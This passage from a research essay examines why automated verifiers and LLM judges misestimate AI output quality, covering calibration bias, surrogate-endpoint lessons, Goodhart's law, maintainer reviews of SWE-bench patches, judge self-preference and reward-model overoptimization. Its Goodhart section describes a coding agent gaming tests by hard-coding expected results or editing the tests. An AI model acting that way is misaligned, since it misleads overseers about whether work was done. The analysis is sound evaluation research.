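| Subtler defects | 80.0 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Retries until accepted | 90.6 | 100.0 | 107.1 | 95.2 | 90.6 |

None of the corrections survives subtler defects. A new random sample of human labels would fix the estimate in every row.

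### Why a weak verifier magnifies the error

Fiedler derives how large the error becomes when two systems share one calibration. Call the new system A and the old one, which supplied the labels, B. The Rogan-Gladen estimate for A uses B's error rates:

estimate = (p_A + q0_B − 1) / J_B

The acceptance rate for A really comes from A's own error rates:

p_A = (1 − q0_A) + J_A·θ_A

Substituting this into the estimate and subtracting the true value θ_A leaves the bias:

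bias = [θ_A·(J_A − J_B) − (q0_A − q0_B)] / J_B

The same expression is easier to read in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

bias = [θ_A·(change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ_A)·(change in specificity)] / J_B

The numerator is the part of the new acceptance rate that comes from the change in the verifier's behaviour. For the subtler defects it is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 points, and dividing by 0.56 gives 7.1 points. With the weaker judge from earlier, whose J is 0.21, the same 20-point loss of specificity would give 19 points. The team would then estimate that 99% of the system's output is acceptable when the true figure is 80%.

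Switching to a different estimator doesn't help. A verifier shrinks the difference between two systems to J times its true size, so any method that reuses one calibration has to multiply the observed difference by 1/J to correct for this. That also multiplies any spurious difference. Fiedler shows that PPI++ could recover the new system's quality from old labels only by setting λ to 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the running example, that means raising λ from 0.66 to 1.79. The smaller λ makes PPI++ overreact less to the subtler defects, but it also makes PPI++ miss most of the real improvement when the model gets better.

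The formula also shows which changes affect the estimate most. In the running example, a real one-point change in sensitivity shifts the estimate by 1.4 points, the same multiplier as for a sampling error in sensitivity, while a one-point fall in specificity raises it by only 0.36 points. The two effects add up if the verifier becomes more lenient towards all outputs, and partly cancel if it becomes less accurate on both good and bad ones.

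Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and treating a clear difference as a warning. Finding no difference is less reassuring than it seems, because J stays the same when sensitivity and specificity shift by equal amounts in opposite directions. If sensitivity rose from 0.96 to 1.00 and specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.56, J would still be 0.56, yet the team would again report 87.1% instead of 80%. In a comparison, only the estimate for the system whose outputs were not labeled is biased, and in one of Fiedler's experiments this bias reversed the apparent order of two models.

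### The condition for reusing a calibration

Landesberg and Narayan state what has to hold for a calibrated score to carry over to a new system. Their starting point is an identity:

true average − average calibrated score = average of (human verdict − calibrated score)

The estimate is correct if and only if the right-hand side is zero for the new system's outputs. In the running example, it is +6.1 points when the model improves and −2.8 points when its defects become subtler. Estimating this average requires human verdicts on the new system's outputs.

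A calibration may not carry over from one system to another, even if both answer the same prompts. Landesberg and Narayan explain that two systems can answer identical requests in different ways, and a judge's biases may apply more to one style than the other. Suppose a judge gives extra credit for length. An answer it grades 4 may be good if it comes from a terse model and mediocre if it comes from a wordy one. They correct for this bias by including answer length in the calibration, but this approach helps only with features that somebody thought to include.

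The condition concerns an average, so errors can cancel. Suppose quality rises to 82% while specificity falls to 0.50. The calibrated score is also 82%, so a check on the average would not reveal a problem. But 10.3% of accepted outputs are now defective, compared with the 9.4% the old calibration implies, and the rejected outputs are better than it implies. A team that uses the score to decide which outputs to leave unread would still be relying on incorrect defect rates.

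Landesberg and Narayan list three ways a calibration can fail, each with its own symptoms:

- **The relationship between score and quality differs between systems.** Rankings of outputs from a single system remain accurate, but comparisons between systems go wrong. In their own test, with GPT-5's grades standing in for human verdicts, a calibration overestimated a deliberately unhelpful system by 31 points on a 100-point scale.
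- **The new scores fall outside the labelled range.** If the old system never scored above 4, there are no labels to show what a 5 is worth. An isotonic curve goes flat at that point and gives a 5 the same value as a 4.
- **The relationship drifts over time.** Errors on recent outputs are larger than errors on older ones. A provider may have updated the judge model, for example, or reviewers may have become stricter.

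### Lessons from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long studied this problem because they often can't wait for the outcome that matters in a clinical trial (the true endpoint). They instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour growth rather than death from cancer. A new treatment corresponds to a new AI system, the surrogate endpoint to the verifier's verdict, and the true endpoint to the human verdict.

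Prentice proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, this strict criterion requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome, so that once researchers know a patient's surrogate history, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help them predict that outcome.

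For a verifier, this means an accepted output must be equally likely to be good whichever system produced it. The agent that retries until it passes meets this criterion, but the improved model doesn't, because 95.6% of its accepted outputs are good instead of 90.6%. An imperfect verifier with fixed error rates can never meet the criterion when quality changes. Landesberg and Narayan's transfer condition is weaker because it requires only the average to be correct.

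A measure that meets the criterion once may not meet it later. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker can qualify as a surrogate under one treatment and fail under another. A checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

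The best-known failure involved heart drugs. People with ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, are more likely to die of heart disease, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the arrhythmias to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart attack survivors whose arrhythmias the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

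Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm. The same can happen with a verifier. Suppose an update makes the agent's code look more conventional, so the verifier now accepts the 320 good outputs it used to reject. The update also introduces a subtle fault into 300 outputs that used to be good, and these still pass. The acceptance rate rises from 84.8% to 88%, while the true share of acceptable outputs falls from 80% to 77%. The verifier still separates good outputs from bad ones about as well as before, with a J of 0.52.

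*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways the surrogate paradox can arise. First, the treatment may harm the outcome in a way the surrogate doesn't capture, as when an update fixes failing tests but adds security holes that no test covers. Second, something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, easy tasks might produce both short code changes and good ones, so telling an agent to write shorter changes would improve the measure but not the code. Third, the treatment may improve the surrogate for some patients and affect the outcome in others, as with the 320 and 300 outputs above.

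*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For AI outputs, they are that a higher score goes with better quality, that the new system scores at least as well as the old one across the whole range, and that the new system's outputs are at least as good as the old system's at any given score. The team can check the second condition without any labels, but checking the third requires reviewing some of the new outputs. In the example, the share of accepted outputs that are good fell from 90.6% to 87.5%, and a few hundred verdicts could easily fail to reveal a difference that small.

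Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on an approach that compares effects on the surrogate with effects on the true outcome across many past trials. For an AI team, the equivalent would be a record of how much the proxy and human verdicts each moved after earlier updates. Such a record is useful because a correlation between scores and quality across individual outputs doesn't show that an update that raises scores will also raise quality. Even with a strong correlation across trials, the risk of the paradox remains when the effects are small, so the method can estimate how large a gain in the surrogate has to be before harm becomes unlikely. It needs a reasonable number of comparable past updates, and a team that has just switched to a very different model may have none.

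### When the measure becomes a target

In all the cases so far, the system could have changed for reasons unrelated to the measure. The problem gets worse when developers, or the system itself, optimize for the score. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both present Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into four mechanisms.

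Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is never perfectly correlated with the goal. Suppose a score is the sum of an output's quality and a random error, both normally distributed with equal spread. If an output scores two points above average, one of those points will, on average, come from quality and the other from error. Choosing outputs with high scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. Calibration can correct for this, as the calibrated score does for the agent that retries until it passes.

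Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where people observed the correlation between the proxy and quality. Among the explanations that reviewers have labelled, shorter ones may be clearer, but an agent that keeps shortening them will eventually leave out something necessary. Reviewers can't detect this from the old labels, which include no explanations that short.

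The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the damage is mild. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality (if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Most of the top scores then come from huge errors, so selecting more strictly makes the result worse. A proxy with this flaw can still look good in an ordinary sample, because a few hundred labels will include very few of the highest-scoring outputs.

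Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict ratings learns to reward length. Selecting answers by that model's score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent works against the measure. A coding agent might recognise the test inputs and return the expected results without solving the problem, or edit the tests. Specificity on those outputs would drop to about zero, and the rejection rate would fall just as it would if the agent had learned to write better code. The 2022 paper states that its experiments were not expected to capture this mechanism, because the models in them weren't capable of such strategies, and that its results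 might not hold for models that were.

An overseer can use old labels to correct for regressional Goodhart, but not for the other three types, because in those cases optimisation changes how a given score relates to quality.

### Mistakes that the verifier shares with the system

A verifier can miss important mistakes even when no one is optimising against it. If an AI agent misreads a requirement and a similar model writes the tests, the tests may contain the same misreading. The code then passes, which looks like evidence that it meets the requirement.

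Shared mistakes also reduce the value of adding more checks. If two verifiers each catch 60% of defects and their errors are independent, together they miss 16%, or 320 of the 2,000 defects in the running example. If both miss the same defects, 800 still get through, and the second verifier adds only some wrong rejections. An agent that fixes everything its own checker flags creates a similar problem, because the remaining defects are mostly ones that a similar verifier would also miss.

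There is little direct evidence on shared mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on AI decision models, cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that such models and LLM judges err on the same items, which limits the benefit of passing cases from a cheap model to an expensive judge. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge its own solutions to short programming problems and used unit tests to determine the correct verdicts. The calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high on average. This result covers one older model on one benchmark, and it doesn't show whether the error came from shared blind spots or from a preference for the model's own style.

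Shared mistakes do no extra harm if the labels come from the system being measured, because they show up as low specificity. They become dangerous when a team calibrates the verifier on one developer's model and then uses it on a model from the verifier's own family. If specificity were 0.60 on the first model and 0.40 on the second, then, as in the subtler-defects example, the second would appear seven points better even though the two were equally good.

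Human reviewers can also start making the same mistakes. If they read the AI's explanation or the judge's verdict before labelling an output, they may overlook the same defects. Their labels would then agree with the verifier more often, and its measured specificity would rise. The calibration would look better because it no longer detected those errors.

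## Experiments comparing automated and human verdicts

The error rates in the running example are invented. To measure real ones, researchers compare a verifier's verdicts with those of a trusted reference on the same outputs and count the disagreements. The reference is ideally a qualified person, but several of these experiments use an answer key or a stronger AI model.

### Maintainers reading code that passed its tests

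SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the patch works. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31. The maintainers reviewed them much as they would any pull request, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

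The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. The researchers treated this as the noise level of human review and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

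Those two gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the models' patches, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So roughly 40% to 60% of the patches that passed were good enough to merge, compared with 90.6% of accepted outputs in the running example. If the grader never fails a good patch, its specificity is 0.55 without the adjustment and 0.64 with it, close to the 0.60 of the example's verifier. The main difference is that far fewer of the patches were good to begin with, so a similar rate of missed defects made bad patches a much larger share of the passes.

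The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 patches, the 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already in their projects' history. That would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger. Other features of the experiment favoured the AI patches. The maintainers knew the patches had passed automated tests, and the researchers asked them to overlook it if a patch didn't include its own tests.

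For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason. Some patches did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests exist to catch the first two kinds of failure, but not the last. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem.
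- Claude 4 Opus hardly raised the maintainers' acceptance rate. Its progress consisted mostly of patches that now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

A rising pass rate therefore meant different things at different times. Even when the researchers counted any patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were only about half those from the grader, so fussiness over the last details did not fully explain the gap.

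The main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. A small check of this assumption used 31 failed patches covering 27 problems. In one of those problems (3.7%), the tests had failed a patch that a maintainer would have accepted. The researchers did not select these patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. The gap would shrink by about 2 points if 3.7% of failed patches were acceptable, and by about 12 points, or half, if 19% were.

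There is weak evidence that the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The estimate comes from five models. Keeping only those that were the best available at their release cuts the difference to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The trend also varies by project. The gap widened by more than 20 points a year for Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 for scikit-learn.

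The grader also overstates performance when scores are expressed as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's verdicts and 8 minutes based on the maintainers'. The researchers are confident that the grader overstates the time horizon, but they consider the data too noisy to tell whether the two sets of verdicts show different rates of progress.

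They also do not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after a review. Better prompting might also resolve many of the complaints about quality. They do not argue that benchmarks provide no information or are useless for comparing models. The newest model in the experiment is now more than a year old, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

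### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI found much more of the opposite error, tests that reject working solutions, in the same benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, a subset that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had such tests, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI's audit makes it harder to assume that a failed test means a bad patch, especially among the hard problems that distinguish the best models from one another. It does not directly contradict the one case in 27, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a working solution, while the maintainers judged particular patches and could reject working code for its style.

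OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200, or 27.4%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. These figures exclude any broken tasks the filter missed, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks.

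Some flawed tests fail correct work because they require implementation details that the task never mentions, and others pass incomplete work because they barely check the requested feature. Thin test coverage was the problem the engineers cited most often on 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents' review put that share at only 4.1%. If that difference reflects real flaws, the automated audit was worst at detecting tests that let bad work through.

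*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of every task, which found 15% to 24% unsolvable because the task was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmer had chosen.

Models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and some may come from models that saw the original solution in training. A team therefore can't correct for broken tasks by assuming they lower every model's score by the same amount.

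Tasks outside programming can often be completed in many valid ways, which makes strict checks riskier. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, examined verifiers for agents that operate office software. In one task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to arrange a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds with a slightly different route, timing or format scores zero, the same as an agent that never tried. In another task, the agent compiles a checklist across ten files, and the grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. One state-of-the-art model scored 0, while two weaker models scored 1.

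The same researchers, at the data company Scale AI, also tested for wrongful acceptance without human reviewers. They had coding models write 603 verifiers, all of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, they changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless. None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document, and 25 still gave it a perfect score. The other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the total by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the number was one of many items they scored.

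Planting a known defect is an easy way to measure specificity, although the defects agents make in practice may be easier or harder to catch. The result also shows that a test on good outputs reveals little. Shi and colleagues compared programmatic verifiers with an AI judge on the same outputs and found that the two agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed, but a verifier that passes everything would agree on 100% of them.

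The AI judge's scores had problems too. It gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5, because the software that prepared the memo for the judge had dropped the charts. With the charts included, the score rose to 0.98.

### A calibration that reversed the ranking

Coding tests at least apply the same checks to every patch. An LLM judge can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, and a calibration borrowed from one model then fails on the other. Fiedler found a severe case in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions.

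The experiment compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The ground truth came from the benchmark's answer key, not human reviewers. The experiment used a random third of the questions for calibration.

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. As judges, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and Gemma 4 had 0.18 and 0.53. Fiedler then estimated Gemma 3's and Qwen's accuracy with the Rogan-Gladen correction, using labels from Qwen's answers alone. Gemma 3 appeared to trail Qwen by 33.0 points with Mistral Large as the judge and by 21.8 with Gemma 4. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a team using either judge would have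 been confident in the wrong choice of model.

The cause was mostly a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. By the bias formula given earlier, this gap and a smaller one in specificity would lower Gemma 3's estimate by about 46 points. The actual error was 52 points, as the estimate was 24.4% instead of 76.6%.

Gemma 4 also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests that the cause is something in those answers rather than a quirk of one judge. The judges had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key covers only the final letter. If Gemma 3 often reached the right letter with sketchy reasoning, the judges may have been right, by their own standard, to reject answers that the key marks as correct.

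Fiedler repeated the comparison in three other subjects. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The PPI++ estimates use labels from both models but no more labels in total than the shared calibration does.

| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, own labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
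| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In mathematics, checking J would not have revealed a problem. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma 3 and 0.52 on Qwen, the judge Gemma 4 had 0.64 and 0.67, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Yet the shared calibration showed a clear winner, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when the two models were practically tied. PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the true difference with both judges.

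PPI++ did less well in biology. It put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler also ran it with twice as many labels, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. Labels for a model's own answers protected the estimate from the judge's bias, but not from an unrepresentative sample. PPI++ relies on the labelled sample when J is close to zero, so its estimate of about 81% for Gemma 3 mostly reflects that the model did better on the labelled third of the questions than on the rest.

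The law result shows how comparing two models can hide a judge's errors. Mistral Large estimated that the models got 72% and 70% of the questions right, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Because it overestimated both by almost the same amount, the raw difference was correct to within a tenth of a point. A team that tested the judge only on this comparison would have trusted it, even though its J was below 0.2.

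von Däniken and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that look up documents before answering questions. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, wrongly accepted 32% of incorrect answers from a system built on Qwen3.5, 38% from one built on Gemma 3 and 43% from one built on Apertus. The judge estimated success rates of 52%, 55% and 57%. The true rates were all between about 30% and 33%, and the Qwen system, which the judge ranked last, was slightly the best. (The paper's calibration table lists 21% for all three, but that figure does not fit the judge's error rates, while the paper's main results do.)

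Adding 5,000 of this judge's verdicts to 200 labelled answers from the Apertus system barely helped. The 95% interval for the success rate narrowed from 12.5 to 11.5 percentage points wide, and the average error hardly changed. However, the reference labels required an exact text match, including capitalization. Some of the "wrongly accepted" answers may have been correct but worded differently, in which case the judge was more accurate than measured.

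### Ranking well while measuring badly

Landesberg and Narayan tested calibrated scores on a larger scale, with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers supplied the calibration
- the same model run again with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system that deliberately gave poor, confusing answers

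GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people, and GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much per answer.

The raw judge scores ordered 90.9% of the system pairs correctly. Calibration that accounted for answer length raised this to 94.4% on average across all sample sizes, and to about 99% when all the prompts were used and 5% of them had reference scores. These comparisons are fairly easy because four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system.

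The effect on the estimated levels was much larger. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw judge scores contained the true value 0% of the time. Calibration cut the typical error from 8.3 points to 2.3 on a 100-point scale, but intervals that treated the calibration curve as exactly known still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage reached about 95% only when the researchers refitted the curve on thousands of resamples of the data and added a PPI-style correction. With reference scores for 5% of 1,000 prompts, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance.

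Those error and coverage figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful system. The researchers tested the transfer condition on each new system. The rerun, the changed prompt and the larger model passed, but the unhelpful system failed by 31 points out of 100. The error did not change its rank, so a team that only wanted to identify the worst system would still have got the right answer.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new systems without generating new answers, by reweighting the first system's answers to resemble what another system would have written. The standard method ordered 38% of pairs of systems correctly and an improved version 47%, both worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The first system rarely wrote the kind of answer typical of the others, so there was little to reweight. The probabilities needed for the weights were also unreliable, even for the system that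 was just a rerun of the first.

Using GPT-5 as the reference limits what the benchmark can establish about human judgement. The judge and the reference are both OpenAI models, and if both overrate fluent but empty answers, the benchmark counts that shared error as accuracy. The experiment shows that a few hundred scores from an expensive model can correct thousands from a cheap one, but it does not measure how well GPT-5's scores match those of qualified people.

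### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several experiments have measured how often AI models share errors and whether judges give higher scores to models that share theirs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The models wrote free-text answers, and the judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each was right. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided a measure of their accuracy and of how similar their mistakes were to each judge's.

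The similarity measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Among models of equal accuracy, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

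This is a correlation across existing models, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers. But a simple mechanism would produce it, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined that mechanism by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 58 of those 80 and on 2 of the other 20, so its true score is 60. If it also repeats 12 of the judge's wrong answers, the judge gives it 58 + 12 = 70. A stronger model is right on 78 of the 80 and on 12 of the other 20, so its true score is 90. If it repeats 6 of the judge's wrong answers, the judge gives it only 78 + 6 = 84, because its 12 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong are marked as errors.

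Throughout the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The study recommends calibrating each judge-model pair separately. The pattern implies that if a team upgrades its system but keeps the same judge, the judge will tend to understate progress once the system becomes more accurate than the judge. This is the opposite of what happens when defects become subtler, which leads the judge to overstate progress.

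The evidence is less settled on whether judges also favour their own writing, beyond sharing its mistakes. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for quality, reports that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly. It also reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from the same family, while Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many findings of self-preference lack a proper baseline. A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is hard, and might equally have preferred a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten judges varied widely. Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points higher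 than others', while a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors.

Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can also depend on the measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge in a medical evaluation when it measured bias by rankings. One of the GPT judges ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones, yet it had the most negative bias of any judge when measured by raw scores. Judges also do not always favor models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the Gemma 4 judge rejected far more correct answers from Gemma 3 than from Qwen.

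The evidence for shared mistakes is stronger, and it limits how much a team gains by adding judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

With k = 9, that gives 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 51 may be errors in the human labels, but label errors would poorly explain the overall pattern, since half of the confusions came from the judges' tendency to report contradictions that the labels did not record.

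Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help, because AI decision models and LLM judges tend to err on the same items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and more capable versions from the same companies did not remove the correlation. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading, or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed but the models had no information about.

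### Which humans the judge agrees with

The choice of human raters can change the result of a comparison as much as the choice of judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from a single automated judge correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

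A better judge would not have agreed more with the crowdworkers. As Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its agreement with the crowdworkers stayed at around 0.04. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, and each one's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the others. But their ratings depended mainly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, while the experts' ratings did distinguish between systems. A team that checked only whether its raters were consistent would have approved both groups, though only the experts' ratings could have helped it choose a system. The comparison does not show why the groups differed, because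 they worked under different procedures, and the experts saw one another's scores before their second round of rating.

A judge's rank also depends on what it is judging. *Reliability without Validity* found that some of its 21 judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks. A good result on summaries or exam questions is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on other material, such as legal advice.

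Side-by-side experiments are the most direct way to measure a verifier's error rates. Both verdicts concern the same output, so easier tasks or a better model can't explain why they differ. But the rates apply only to the outputs sampled and the standard used as the reference: whether a maintainer would merge the code, whether the final letter is right, or how GPT-5 grades an answer. The outputs in all of these experiments were fixed before the comparison began, so none of the experiments measured how the error rates change when a system learns from the verifier's verdicts.

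## Experiments in which systems are trained against their own measure

To see what happens when a system is trained against a proxy measure, researchers have to measure output quality separately at every stage of training. This takes more human judgments than they can afford to collect, so in most of these experiments the separate measure is also a proxy for human judgment.

### Quality rises, then falls

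In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation at OpenAI. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a system's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score.

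They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the system writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the system's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, the researchers measured how far the system had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence:

KL = average of log(probability of an answer now / its probability originally)

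The average runs over the optimised system's answers. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of about 150 answers then gives the largest gain, 0.8 standard deviations, while choosing the best of 22,000 gives only 0.6. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a team without gold scores can't tell when it has passed the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended the test to 60,000.

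β fell smoothly as proxy models grew larger, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Increasing the size of the optimised system from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where quality peaked. A penalty for moving away from the original system, a common precaution, had the same effect on quality as stopping early.

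### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a system directly on preference comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. The 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve. The evidence therefore supports the general pattern better than either exact formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reused the gold-model design and found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

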